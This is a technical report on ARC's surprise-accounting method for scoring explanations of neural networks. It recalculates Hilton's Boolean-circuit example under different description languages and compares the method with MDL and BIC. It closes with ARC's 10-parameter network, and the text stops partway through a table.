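# How the choice of description language affects surprise accounting for neural networks

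## How surprise accounting scores an explanation

Surprise accounting is a method for scoring explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, described it in June 2024 in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. The score is the sum of two quantities measured in bits, and lower is better. The explanation cost is the number of bits used to state the explanation, and the leftover surprise is how unexpected the behavior still is to someone who has the explanation.

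total surprise = explanation cost + leftover surprise

People can measure what a neural network does long before they can explain it. A network is a long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs come out right. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, notes that anyone can give the language model GPT-5.6 a batch of randomly generated math problems and count how many it solves, but nobody can predict that count by analyzing how the model works. He argues that when a computation surprises mathematicians or physicists, they nearly always come to understand it well enough for their analysis to roughly match the experiment. ARC is betting that people can understand neural networks equally well.

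Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks from their weights and internal activity, has no settled standard for a successful explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists as open what it means to understand a network mechanistically, and how much confidence an explanation deserves when several descriptions fit the same behavior. Surprise accounting offers one standard, which is to prefer the explanation with the lowest total surprise. Suppose a network has memorized some facts, and someone explains it with a table of every question and the network's reply. On ARC's view, the table is good enough if no other explanation has a lower total. If the network generalizes in some way, an explanation that uses this may need fewer bits, and would then be preferred to the table.

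The catch is that nobody can count the bits in a statement without first choosing a language to state it in.

### Bits, codes and probabilities

An event with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits. A fair coin landing heads has 1 bit of surprise, ten heads in a row (probability 1/1024) have 10 bits, and a certain event has none. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so their surprises add.

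Bits also measure the length of a message, and the two uses of the word are much closer than they look. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, takes three symbols and writes a as 0, b as 10 and c as 11. None of these codewords is the beginning of another, so a reader can split any run of digits back into symbols. If c were 01 instead, the digits 010 could mean a then b, or c then a. A code without this defect is a prefix code, and Kraft's inequality gives the exact condition for one to exist. For codewords of lengths L₁, L₂ and so on, there is a prefix code with those lengths if and only if

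2^(−L₁) + 2^(−L₂) + … ≤ 1.

For Grünwald's three codewords, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, the maximum allowed. Shortening b's codeword to one digit without changing the other two lengths would raise the sum to 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 5/4, so no such code exists.

Numbers that add up to at most one can serve as probabilities, so the code gives *a* probability 1/2 and gives *b* and *c* 1/4 each. Conversely, any probabilities have a prefix code whose lengths are −log₂ p, rounded up to whole digits. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore use "description language" for any assignment of lengths that satisfies Kraft's inequality. The most important consequence here, which they also point out, is that short descriptions are scarce, since at most 2^k things can have a description of k bits or fewer.

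A description language specifies which statements are permitted and how many bits each one takes. This is equivalent to assigning each statement a probability in advance, with fewer bits meaning a higher probability. No language can make every statement short, because the probabilities can't sum to more than 1. Once they reach that limit, using fewer bits for one statement means using more for another.

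A low score is evidence of understanding only if the description language was fixed in advance. Grünwald notes that anyone who has already seen the data can design a code in which exactly that data has the codeword 1. Similarly, someone who studied a network before choosing the language could describe almost any explanation they favored in very few bits.

### Heuristic explanations and proofs

ARC arrived at the score by way of formal proof. A proof that a network performs well is a very strict kind of explanation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much computation such proofs need and how much accuracy they guarantee. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on every possible sequence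 proves its exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations. A proof that uses some knowledge of the mechanism needs only about 2^25 operations but guarantees just 95.3%. Another needs about 2^21 and guarantees 70.2%.

The guarantees weaken because a proof has to cover the worst case for whatever it leaves unexplained. Parts of a network look like noise to researchers. When they don't know how the noise in one part combines with the noise in the next, they must allow for the most damaging combination, and this worst case grows quickly even where the real noise is small.

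Unlike a valid proof, a heuristic explanation offers no guarantee and can always be revised when someone points out new structure. It assumes there is no structure beyond what has been pointed out so far, and gives a best guess on that basis. The idea comes from *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), whose main example is the twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. If nobody knows of any connection between "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime", the default is to multiply the probabilities, which gives about N/ln² N pairs below N. Accounting for the known connections, such as the fact that x + 2 is odd whenever x is an odd prime, raises this estimate by about 30%. For x and x + 1, the same default gives an estimate that is far too high, and it drops to almost zero once someone points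 out that one of the two numbers must be even.

A proof verifier is a program that takes a statement and a candidate proof and returns "proved", "disproved" or no verdict. Christiano and colleagues instead want an estimator, a fixed procedure that takes a question and any set of arguments, even an empty one, and always returns a number. They listed six properties that a reasonable estimator should have but knew of no estimator with all six, so the notion is still partly informal. ARC now prefers to call the estimator's output a "mechanistic estimate".

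For the network that picks the largest of four numbers, ARC produced a heuristic explanation that approximates the error terms that the proofs bound. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. But we still need a way to compare heuristic explanations with one another. Proofs can be compared by their length and by the tightness of their bounds, but there is no fixed way to trade one off against the other. Surprise accounting replaces length with the surprise of the explanation itself and tightness with the surprise that remains given the explanation, and it measures both in the same unit. ARC informally describes the surprise of the explanation as the number of times it "just worked out" for no apparent reason, or as its number of free parameters.

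### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Hilton's worked example is small enough to score by hand. It is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with 8 inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The circuit has an upper and a lower half, which both take the same 8 inputs. In each half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two more gates combine those four results in pairs, and a seventh gate combines the last two. A final OR gate combines the outputs of the two halves. Any wire into a gate may carry a NOT, which flips the value. The circuit looks random apart from its tree shape, but it seems to output TRUE for every input.

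With no explanation, the output for each of the 2^8 = 256 possible inputs is treated as a coin flip. The explanation is 0 bits long, and 256 bits of surprise remain, one for each input. A brute-force proof would also have to check 256 cases.

The simplest observation is that the final gate is an OR. On random inputs, an OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the leftover surprise drops by nearly 150 bits, to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits. ARC counts 1 bit for the observation, because the gate could equally well have been an AND, which brings the total to 107.25 bits. This is still far from a proof, because an OR gate can output FALSE, and nothing so far rules out that this one does so on a quarter of the inputs.

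Next, the explanation describes the NOTs by pairing each wire in the upper half with its counterpart in the lower half. In the 8 pairs that come straight from the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT. In the 7 later pairs, including the pair that enters the final OR, either both wires have a NOT or neither does. Specifying "same" or "different" takes 1 bit per pair, so the explanation grows by 15 bits, to a total of 16.

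The two halves now receive opposite values, a correlation of −1. The effect of the first layer of gates depends on their types, which the explanation has not yet specified. If a gate is an AND and its counterpart an OR, their outputs are still always opposite. If both are the same type, their outputs agree on exactly half of the inputs, so the opposition disappears. The two cases are equally likely, so the correlation halves to −0.5. By similar reasoning, it is −0.25 after the second layer and −0.125 at the final gate. That gate is an OR, which outputs FALSE only when both inputs are FALSE. The chance of this falls from 0.25 to 0.21875, so the chance of TRUE rises to 0.78125. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.78125), or about 91.17 bits, and the total is 107.17 bits. Describing the pattern takes fifteen bits and removes just over fifteen bits of surprise, so on its own it barely lowers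 the total.

The last part of the explanation is that the lower half has an OR gate wherever the upper half has an AND gate, and the reverse. There are 7 such pairs, which add 1 bit each and bring the explanation's total to 23 bits. De Morgan's laws state that "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", and likewise with "and" and "or" exchanged. Applying them layer by layer shows that the lower half computes the exact negation of the upper half. The final gate therefore always receives one TRUE and one FALSE and outputs TRUE, so the remaining surprise is 0.

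| Explanation | Explanation cost | Leftover surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR gate and pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Full pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The full pattern amounts to a proof. Anyone can check its 23 facts on the diagram, and the conclusion follows from them by logic alone. The two earlier explanations each presumed independence somewhere, so a later discovery could upset them, and the last discovery did. ARC does not expect the best explanation to be a proof in general. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, whose outputs are designed to look random, probably nobody could do better than to treat them as random.

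The 23 bits also correspond to a probability. The circuit has 15 gates and 30 wires into gates, so drawing one at random takes 45 two-way choices: AND or OR for each gate, and NOT or no NOT for each wire. The full pattern fixes 23 of these choices and leaves 22 free, so 2^22 of the 2^45 possible circuits have the pattern. That is one in 2^23, or about one in 8.4 million (own calculation). The explanation doesn't specify which upper gates are ANDs, and it doesn't need to.

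This count also shows that the 256 bits in the first row of the table overstate how improbable it is for a circuit to always output TRUE. Every circuit with the pattern does so, which means a randomly drawn circuit does so with probability at least 1 in 2^23, far higher than 1 in 2^256. The 256-bit figure comes from treating the 256 outputs as independent before anyone has noticed a reason not to.

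Hilton built the circuit by choosing the upper half at random, copying and negating it to get the lower half, and joining the two with an OR. A cleverer explanation could therefore get below 23 only if the circuit had further structure that arose by fluke. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses the same reasoning in its general test, which compares the total with the bits of optimization, roughly how improbable the selected circuit or network would have been under random choice. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. *AlgZoo*, which ARC published in January 2026, still defines a "full understanding" of a network this way, although for practical purposes ARC now looks at accuracy for a given amount of compute.

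### The contrast with minimum description length

The same sum appears in the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 on. Under MDL, statisticians choose the hypothesis H that minimizes L(H) + L(D|H), the bits needed to describe the hypothesis plus the bits needed to describe the data D given the hypothesis. Grünwald's standard illustration is fitting a curve to scattered points. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors to encode, while a curve through every point leaves no errors but has many coefficients to encode. The total is usually smallest for a curve somewhere between the two.

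When a LessWrong reader asked how surprise accounting differs from minimum description length (MDL), Hilton replied that the basic idea is the same but the problem is different. MDL is a way to choose a model for a dataset. In the circuit example, the dataset would presumably be the 256 inputs, each paired with the output TRUE, and the shortest model would be a circuit that ignores its inputs and outputs TRUE. If it must be built from AND, OR and NOT gates, "x₁ or not x₁" is enough. No other model summarizes the data more briefly, but this one doesn't answer Hilton's question, because it replaces the circuit that needed explaining. Surprise accounting takes the given circuit as fixed and scores explanations of why that circuit, with its particular 15 gates, never outputs FALSE.

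Surprise accounting differs from the simple two-part version of MDL, but it shares a weakness that Grünwald finds there. Two-part MDL adds the length of the hypothesis to the length of the data given the hypothesis. Once a hypothesis assigns probabilities to the data, −log₂ of the probability is the only reasonable length for the data. But the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another, and Grünwald warns that the procedure is then "in danger of becoming arbitrary". Similarly, in surprise accounting, the step from 0.75 to 106.25 bits is arithmetic once the final gate is known to be an OR, but counting 1 bit for noticing the OR is a choice.

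Another reader asked about that bit, and Hilton agreed that it rested on a "somewhat arbitrary choice to consider only OR and AND gates". The scores depend on a reference class, which is the probability distribution over circuits used to judge how surprising a noticed fact is. Here, each two-input gate is randomly AND or OR, and each wire into such a gate randomly has a NOT or doesn't. ARC would like to allow explanations that use other reference classes, several at once, or even "subjective" ones that correspond to no precise distribution. Hilton said the arbitrary choice of reference class was an obstacle to formalizing heuristic explanations and surprise accounting. Hilton added that ARC was preparing a paper on the subject, but "unfortunately the core issue remains unresolved".

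## The Boolean circuit rescored in other languages

Hilton's reference class is one of many that could be used for the circuit. NOTs might be rarer than he assumed, an explanation might have to specify which gate it refers to, or a language might have a single word for the whole pattern. The circuit is small enough that we can change one of these conventions at a time and add up the bits again. The baseline totals are 107.25 bits for noticing the final OR gate, 107.17 for also noticing the pattern of NOTs, and 23 for the full pattern. The rescored totals are this report's own calculations.

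### Names and frequencies

Suppose someone redraws the circuit with the labels AND and OR swapped in the lower half only, so that a lower gate labeled "AND" computes OR. The two gates in each of the seven pairs, which had different labels in the original notation, now have the same label. Under the uniform reference class, "same" and "different" each have probability 1/2, so the seven pairs still contribute 7 bits and the total is still 23 bits.

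This doesn't depend on the even split. If 70% of gates were ANDs, the two gates in a pair would differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and seven such pairs would have a total surprise of 8.8 bits. After the swap, only 30% of the lower gates have the label "AND", so the labels match with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, which is again 0.42. The surprise would change only if someone swapped the words but not the percentages. The labels would then match with probability 0.58, and the seven pairs would have a total surprise of 5.5 bits. But that would assume that ANDs are common in the upper half and rare in the lower half, which changes the belief about circuits as well as the notation.

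Frequencies, unlike names, can change the ranking. If each wire has a NOT with probability 0.3 instead of 0.5, a pair of wires with exactly one NOT has probability 0.42 and takes 1.25 bits to describe, while a pair with two NOTs or none has probability 0.58 and takes 0.79 bits. The circuit has eight pairs of the first kind and seven of the second, so the NOT pattern takes 15.5 bits instead of 15. The leftover surprise is still 91.17 bits, because the frequency of NOTs doesn't affect how quickly the correlation between the two halves fades. The total is 107.7 bits. The explanation that includes only the final OR gate doesn't involve NOTs, so its total stays at 107.25 bits, which is now the lower of the two. The full pattern goes from 23 to 23.5 bits and still has by far the lowest total.

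The first two explanations swap ranks once the NOT probability drops just below 0.4 or rises just above 0.6. For the full pattern to score worse than the final OR gate, the probability would have to be about 1 in 11,000. Hilton chose the upper half's NOTs at random, presumably with equal chances, so 0.5 is a sensible frequency for his circuit, but nobody has a comparable record for a trained network.

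The set of allowed gates is also a choice. One LessWrong reader suggested using one bit per circuit to say whether it uses only ANDs and ORs or all possible gates. This adds 1 bit to every explanation that mentions a gate, so the ranking doesn't change and the full pattern takes 24 bits. Specifying each gate separately takes more. There are 16 possible two-input gates, because each of the four input combinations can give TRUE or FALSE. If all 16 are equally likely, stating that the final gate is an OR takes 4 bits. Every gate has exactly one De Morgan counterpart, the gate that gives the opposite output on opposite inputs, so each of the seven gate pairs also takes 4 bits. The full pattern then takes 4 + 15 + 28 = 47 bits.

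The full pattern still has the lowest total, but the pattern of NOTs no longer removes any surprise on its own. Two gates drawn independently from all 16 give unrelated outputs even when their inputs are exact opposites, so the correlation between the halves is gone after one layer. The NOT pattern's total is 125.25 bits, compared with 110.25 for the final OR gate. The choice of language therefore affects the leftover surprise as well as the number of bits needed to state the explanation, because it determines what someone should expect from the parts of the circuit that the explanation leaves out.

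### Saying which gate

Another objection on LessWrong was that "the final gate is an OR" must take more than 1 bit, because it also has to specify which gate is meant. Specifying the gate takes roughly the logarithm of the number of gates, which for 15 gates is log₂ 15, or 3.9 bits.

ARC's count avoids such addresses by going through the wires and gates in a fixed order. Fifteen answers of "same" or "different" are enough if the reader already knows which pair each answer is about. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which proposes a way to split a network's weights into components, compares the two styles of coding. With C components whose contributions take α bits each, a dense code lists all of them in order and uses Cα bits. A sparse code lists only the components active on a given input, using α bits for each contribution and log₂ C bits for its address. For 15 gates at 1 bit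 each, the dense code takes 15 bits and the sparse code takes about 4.9 bits per gate listed, so the sparse code is shorter when it lists three gates or fewer.

Interpretability researchers count addresses in practice. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes sparse dictionary learning, a popular way to break a network's internal activity into features, as a search for short descriptions that list the indices of the active features and their strengths. The paper's own method, VPD, does something similar with pieces of the weights. The paper also warns that a short description of the weights used on an input is only a proxy for a short description of the computation they carry out.

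If every explanation of the circuit must include addresses, the score for the final OR gate rises from 107.25 to 111.2 bits. For the full pattern, the obvious approach is to name each pair separately. There are 435 ways to pick two wires out of 30, so each of the 15 wire pairs needs an address of 8.8 bits, for a total of 131.5 bits. There are 105 ways to pick two gates out of 15, so the seven gate pairs need 47 bits. Adding the final gate's address and the original 23 bits gives 205.4. The full pattern proves that the circuit always outputs TRUE, but its score is now 94 bits worse than that of an observation about one gate. The NOT pattern scores 242.5, not much better than no explanation.

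But this language wastes many codewords on different orderings of the same 15 pairs and on invalid lists that use a wire twice. A better code numbers the roughly 6.2 × 10¹⁵ ways to divide 30 wires into 15 pairs and states only the number of the one used, which takes 52.5 bits instead of 131.5. About half of the saving comes from ignoring the order and half from dropping the invalid lists. The 14 gates other than the final one can form seven pairs in 135,135 ways, so specifying their pairing takes 17 bits. The full pattern now takes 96.4 bits and again beats the final OR gate.

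Quinlan and Rivest (1989) describe the same problem in machine learning in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have a table of objects and their attributes, but only the sender's copy includes each object's class. The sender transmits a decision tree, a flowchart that guesses the class from the attributes, followed by a list of the exceptions. The best tree is the one that makes the whole message shortest. They warn that an inefficient code for trees makes the chosen tree too small, and an inefficient code for exceptions makes it too large. In the circuit, separate addresses are an inefficient code for explanations, so the explanation that scores best is too small.

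They code the positions of exceptions jointly too. The sender states the number of exceptions, k, and then which of the possible sets of k positions is correct. One of their tables has 14 Saturday mornings, nine of them suitable for some unspecified activity. Stating the number takes log₂ 15 bits and picking one of the 2,002 possible sets takes log₂ 2002, for a total of 14.9 bits. This is slightly more than the 14 bits needed to send the column as it stands, because the code saves bits only when k is small. Naming the nine mornings one at a time would take 34 bits (own calculation).

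Having two codewords for the same explanation is wasteful under any reference class, so anyone can spot this kind of waste without knowing how common different circuits are. That rules out the 205-bit score, or at least gives a good reason to ignore it, but it doesn't help to choose between 96 and 23. The 96-bit code assigns equal probability to every pairing of the wires, including absurd ones that match an input wire with a wire into the final gate, while the 23-bit code assumes the correct pairing. Someone who has seen that the two halves have the same shape and the same inputs would probably want something in between, such as a short rule that pairs gates that depend on the same inputs.

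### A word for the whole pattern

Another language could have a ready-made statement, "one half is the De Morgan dual of the other", with probability 1/4, so it takes 2 bits. This statement covers all seven gate pairs and the 14 wire pairs that lead into them, which took 21 bits in the original language. Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes 1 more bit, and so does specifying that the two wires into it either both have a NOT or both lack one. The full pattern therefore takes 4 bits.

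The other statements share the remaining probability of 3/4, so each explanation that doesn't use the new statement becomes log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, longer. Kraft's inequality guarantees that a short codeword makes others longer, but the penalty is surprisingly small here because it is spread across every other explanation. Someone who has already seen the circuit can shorten the winning explanation from 23 bits to 4 while adding less than half a bit to each of the others.

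The ranking stays the same, but the score of 4 doesn't mean the same thing as the earlier score of 23. In the matching reference class, a quarter of all circuits have dual halves, and at least one in 16 always outputs TRUE. Someone who expected this would not find Hilton's circuit very puzzling, even before seeing an explanation.

One remedy is to count each new word toward the total. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) does this for a program that learns a vocabulary for describing events. The event "John gave Mary the book" can be written with a general operator for moving a property from one thing to another, which has four slots, for the giver, the receiver, the property (*has*) and the book. The program counts 1 unit for selecting the operator and 4 for the slots. A specialized operator for changes of possession already includes *has*, so each use takes 4 units instead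 of 5. Adding that operator to the vocabulary adds 5 units, once. With 110 such events in the data, it saves 110 units, far more than the 5 it adds.

Even this simple example depends on a convention, because the count is a quick search heuristic that counts selecting an operator as 1 unit whether the library has 4 operators or 14. If each selection instead took log₂ of the library size in bits, selecting from 14 would take 1.8 bits more than selecting from 4, so the specialized operator would save bits per use only if the slot it removes took more than 1.8 bits (own calculation).

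For the circuit, the length of a definition of "De Morgan dual" again depends on the language. Suppose it takes 100 bits. Describing the full pattern then takes 104 bits with the new word, including its definition, and 23 without it, so the word isn't worth defining for this circuit alone. The word saves 19 bits on each circuit of the same kind, so defining it shortens the total description once there are six or more. A new word has some claim to be part of the language if it shortens the explanations of many networks, but is suspect if it applies to only one.

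### How many cases to count

Only one of the two parts of the score depends on the number of cases. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), which uses minimum description length to predict which features a network will learn, separates a fixed number of bits for the model from a variable number, which is the average bits per case times N, the number of cases. In the circuit, the final OR gate leaves 0.415 bits per case and the full pattern leaves none. ARC sets N to 256, the number of possible inputs, which seems like the right choice for a circuit this small, but the choice of N has a large effect on the result, as the last column shows.

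| Language (own calculations, in bits) | Final OR | OR and NOTs | Full pattern | Cases needed for the full pattern to beat the final OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 107.25 | 107.17 | 23 | 54 |
| NOTs with probability 0.3 | 107.25 | 107.7 | 23.5 | 55 |
| All 16 gate types | 110.25 | 125.25 | 47 | 104 |
| Separate addresses | 111.2 | 242.5 | 205.4 | 484 |
| Joint addresses | 111.2 | 163.5 | 96.4 | 221 |
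| A word for "dual" | 107.7 | 107.6 | 4 | 7 |

In the language with separate addresses, the full pattern takes about 200 more bits to state than the final OR gate. It saves 0.415 bits per case, so it would need 484 cases to make up the difference, but the circuit has only 256. If the circuit had twice as many cases and were otherwise the same, the full pattern would have the lower total surprise in all six languages.

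The number of cases also explains why the pattern of NOTs barely beat the final OR gate in the original scoring. The pattern lowers the leftover surprise by 0.0589 bits per case and adds 15 bits to the explanation, so it breaks even at 254.7 cases. The circuit happens to have 256, so that row of ARC's example comes out slightly ahead, but with 254 cases it would have come out behind.

### Samples, precision and point estimates

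A real network has too many possible inputs to sum over. When a LessWrong reader asked how surprise accounting would work in such a case, Hilton answered that sampling would be the most natural way to estimate total surprise. One could, for example, look for the best explanation of the claim that a model does some bad thing less than once in a million times. He thought the 23-bit explanation would probably still be the best for the weaker claim that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs. That seems right, since with only the final OR gate as an explanation, the chance of at most two FALSE outputs in 256 corresponds to 94.4 bits, for a total of 95.4 bits (own calculation).

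Whoever does the sampling chooses N, and that choice can change which description scores better. With separate addresses, the final OR gate totals 129 bits on 300 random inputs, less than the full pattern's 205. On 1,000 random inputs, it totals 420 bits for the same circuit, more than the full pattern. Most of those 1,000 draws are also repeats, since there are only 256 possible inputs, and it's hard to see why a repeat should add surprise when a fixed circuit always gives the same output for the same input.

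Statisticians know this problem from the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a formula for choosing between models that the Alignment Research Center describes as very similar to its own total. In bits, BIC adds about ½ log₂ n for each parameter, where n is the sample size, to the surprise of the data given the fitted model. *Prior based Bayesian information criterion* (2019) lists "What is n?" as one of BIC's problems. When each of n observations is a vector of p numbers, people often mistakenly use np as the sample size. For 100 observations of 50 numbers each, the correct sample size gives 3.3 bits per parameter, and the mistaken one gives 6.1 (own calculation).

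Sometimes there is no agreed sample size. Berger, Bayarri and Pericchi (2014), in *The Effective Sample Size*, point out that it is well defined for independent, identically distributed real numbers, but not for vectors or dependent observations. They propose a definition that works for fairly general linear models. However, a neural network is not a linear model, and neighboring words in its input text are far from independent.

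Roos notes in *Information-Theoretic Modeling* that a real number can't be encoded with infinite precision, so continuous outputs also have to be rounded to some step size δ. If two explanations both predict outputs with a bell-shaped error, the choice of δ makes little difference to which one scores better, because halving δ adds 1 bit per case to both and leaves the gap between them unchanged.

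An exact explanation, by contrast, leaves no surprise at any step size. Suppose one explanation takes 1,000 bits to state and predicts 100 outputs exactly, while another takes 20 bits and predicts them with a standard error of 1. If outputs are rounded to 0.01, the rough explanation leaves about 8.7 bits of surprise per case, and its total of 889 bits is lower than the exact explanation's 1,000. If outputs are rounded to 0.001, it leaves about 12 bits per case, and its total of 1,221 is higher (own calculation). Adding decimal places always favors the exact explanation, and neither explanation determines how many decimal places matter.

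Precision also affects how many parts an explanation has. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* considers two simple components that are usually active together. They can be listed separately, each with its own address, or merged into one component with a single address and two strengths. Merging saves an address when both are active but wastes α bits when only one is. It shortens the description on average if both are active on more than α/(α + log₂ C) of the inputs that use either. With C = 1,000 components, the threshold is about 45% for α = 8 and 76% for α = 32 (own calculation). Two components that are both active on 60% of those inputs therefore count as one mechanism at 8 bits of precision and as two at 32 bits. The paper treats α as a setting for the resolution of the decomposition.

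In *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) applies surprise accounting to a trained network with 10 parameters and continuous inputs. The network takes two random numbers from a bell curve and picks the position of the smaller one, failing about once in 13,000 tries. The explanation divides the possible inputs into regions in which the output is a linear function of the two numbers. ARC counts 14 bits to check the signs and rough sizes of the weights, and 4 bits to note which of two coefficients is larger in each of four regions. In the other two regions the coefficients agree to within 1 part in 2¹¹, which adds 11 bits per region. The total is around 40 bits, and ARC takes the leftover surprise to be close to 0 because the calculation of the accuracy was essentially exact.

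That last step works because the behavior to explain is a single number, the network's accuracy, whereas in the Boolean circuit it was a list of 256 outputs. If the behavior here were also a list of results, someone who knew only the error rate would have about 0.0012 bits of surprise left per input, because they couldn't predict which inputs the network would get wrong. This adds up to only 1.2 bits over a thousand inputs, but about 1,160 bits over a million, far more than the 40 bits in the explanation (own calculation). A more detailed explanation of exactly where the network fails could remove much of this surprise, but it would take more bits to state.

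An estimator that returns "95%" for a network whose accuracy is 95.3% has made a small error, but we can't calculate the surprise because a bare number gives no probability for any other value. ARC's *AlgZoo* allows for this by counting the surprise that remains after the estimate "and its uncertainty", but someone still has to supply the uncertainty. With a bell curve around the estimate and accuracies rounded to the nearest 0.1 percentage points, the surprise from this 0.3-point miss is 7.4 bits if the standard error is 0.1 points, 3.6 bits if it is 0.3, and 4.7 bits if it is 1 (own calculation), even though the estimate is the same. A method that picked the standard error after seeing the true accuracy would always look well calibrated, so the rule for choosing it has to be fixed beforehand, like the rest of the language.

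### Fragile and robust rankings

Changing the description language reverses the order of two explanations only if it shifts the difference between their totals by more than the current lead. In the original scoring, the NOT pattern leads the final OR gate by 0.08 bits, and almost any change to the reference class would reverse that order. The full pattern leads by 84 bits. Joint addresses reduce that lead by 69.5 bits, so the full pattern stays ahead, but separate addresses shift the difference by 178 bits and put it behind.

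We can also measure a lead by changing the relative weight of explanation bits and surprise bits until the lead disappears. Quinlan and Rivest let the tree and the exceptions have different weights. A heavy enough weight on the tree leaves a single node that predicts the most common class, and a heavy enough weight on exceptions leaves a perfect tree, if one exists. In the original language, the full pattern beats the final OR gate until a bit of explanation counts for more than 4.8 bits of leftover surprise. With joint addresses, the limit is 1.16, so the full pattern wins at equal weights but would lose if explanation bits counted 20% more (own calculations).

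Such leads grow with the size of the problem. A circuit built in the same way but with 16 inputs has 65,536 possible input combinations, and the final OR gate leaves about 27,200 bits of surprise. Describing the full pattern takes 47 bits in the original language and 522 with separate addresses, so the full pattern now wins even in the wasteful language (own calculation). The number of cases doubles with every added input, while the pattern's description grows roughly in proportion to the number of gates. If one explanation leaves less surprise per case than another, it will win in any language that can state both, given enough cases. For universal languages, which can express anything a computer can, this becomes a general theorem.

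Adding cases doesn't help to rank two explanations that leave equally little surprise per case. Suppose two researchers each have an exact explanation of the same circuit, one based on dual halves and the other on a different symmetry. Both explanations leave 0 bits of surprise over 256 cases and over 65,536, so their ranking depends entirely on how many bits it takes to state each one, and that depends on the description language. This is awkward because people most want to compare explanations that are exact or nearly exact.

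Even a fragile ranking between two poor explanations can affect the search for a good one. The Alignment Research Center suggested setting up a generic explanation with free parameters, such as "same" or "different" for each pair of wires, and adjusting them by gradient descent to minimize total surprise. A simpler search would add one pattern at a time and keep it only if the total falls. In the original language, the total falls from 107.25 bits to 107.17 and then to 23. With NOTs at probability 0.3, adding the NOT pattern first raises the total to 107.7. Adding the gate pattern first raises it to 114.25, because knowing that gates are opposite doesn't help until the NOTs are in place. The search therefore stops at the final OR gate and never reaches the 23.5-bit explanation two steps away.

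## Languages for weights: scale, precision and symmetry

A gate in Hilton's circuit is either an AND or an OR, but a weight in a trained network can be any real number. Explanations of trained networks therefore state coarse facts, such as a weight's sign, its rough size, or whether two quantities are nearly equal. The reference class used to calculate the bits for each fact is a distribution over weights.

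ARC's 40-bit explanation of a 10-parameter network is short enough to check line by line, and doing so shows that several of the bits are unnecessary.

### The 10-parameter network

The network reads a number x, then a number y, and should pick the position of the second-largest, which for two numbers is the smaller. It has two hidden neurons. Two weights connect the input to the neurons, four recurrent weights feed the neurons' previous values back into them, and four carry their final values to two outputs, one per position. Each neuron applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0 and leaves positive values unchanged.

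The Alignment Research Center starts by rescaling the neurons. It multiplies every weight into a neuron by a positive number k and divides every weight out of it by k. Because ReLU(kz) = k × ReLU(z), the neuron's value becomes k times larger, but the smaller outgoing weights cancel this, so the network computes exactly the same function. With a suitable k for each neuron, the two input weights become +1 and −1.

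In this standard form, each neuron feeds back into itself with a negative weight of size at most 1 (call these −a and −a′) and into the other neuron with a positive weight of at least 1 (b and b′). Suppose x is positive. After the first step, the first neuron holds x and the second holds 0. After the second step, they hold ReLU(y − ax) and ReLU(bx − y). The network's choice depends only on D, the second output minus the first. The first neuron lowers D with some weight v₁ and the second raises it with some weight v₂, which leaves three cases:

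- If y is below ax, only the second neuron is active, and D = v₂(bx − y).
- If y is above bx, only the first neuron is active, and D = v₁(ax − y).
- If y is in between, both are active, and D = (v₁a + v₂b)x − (v₁ + v₂)y.

D should be positive exactly when y is the smaller number. In the first two cases D always has the correct sign, because a is at most 1 and b is at least 1. In the third, D has the correct sign for all inputs only if the coefficients of x and y are equal. In the trained network they agree to within about 1 part in 2¹¹. When x is negative, there are three more cases of the same kind, with a′ and b′.

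For inputs from a bell curve, every direction in the x–y plane is equally likely, so the error rate is the fraction of the circle between the line x = y and the line where the network actually switches. This is about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate that ARC measured. The analysis also shows that setting all four recurrent weights to size exactly 1 and the output weights to +1 and −1 would make the network exactly 100% accurate.

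### Bits that the explanation can leave out

ARC doesn't count steps that would hold for any weights, such as the rescaling or the deduction of the cases. By that rule, it could also have left out the 4 bits for comparing coefficients, which count the same facts a second time. In the first case above, the coefficients are v₂b and v₂, so which one is larger depends on whether b exceeds 1, and that is already given in the explanation. The same is true in the other three regions where only one neuron is active.

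The four output weights also matter only through D. Adding the same amount to both weights leaving a neuron doesn't change D, so two signs are enough where ARC counts four. Finally, the numbering of the neurons is arbitrary, so the neuron with the positive input weight can come first by convention. The description then only has to state that the two input weights have opposite signs, which takes 1 bit instead of the 2 needed to give each sign separately.

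| Fact (right-hand column: own calculation) | Bits in ARC's count | Bits without repeats and symmetries |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling to standard form | 0 | 0 |
| Signs of the input weights | 2 | 1 |
| Signs of the recurrent weights | 4 | 4 |
| Signs of the output weights | 4 | 2 |
| Recurrent weights above or below 1 in size | 4 | 4 |
| Larger coefficient in four regions | 4 | 0 |
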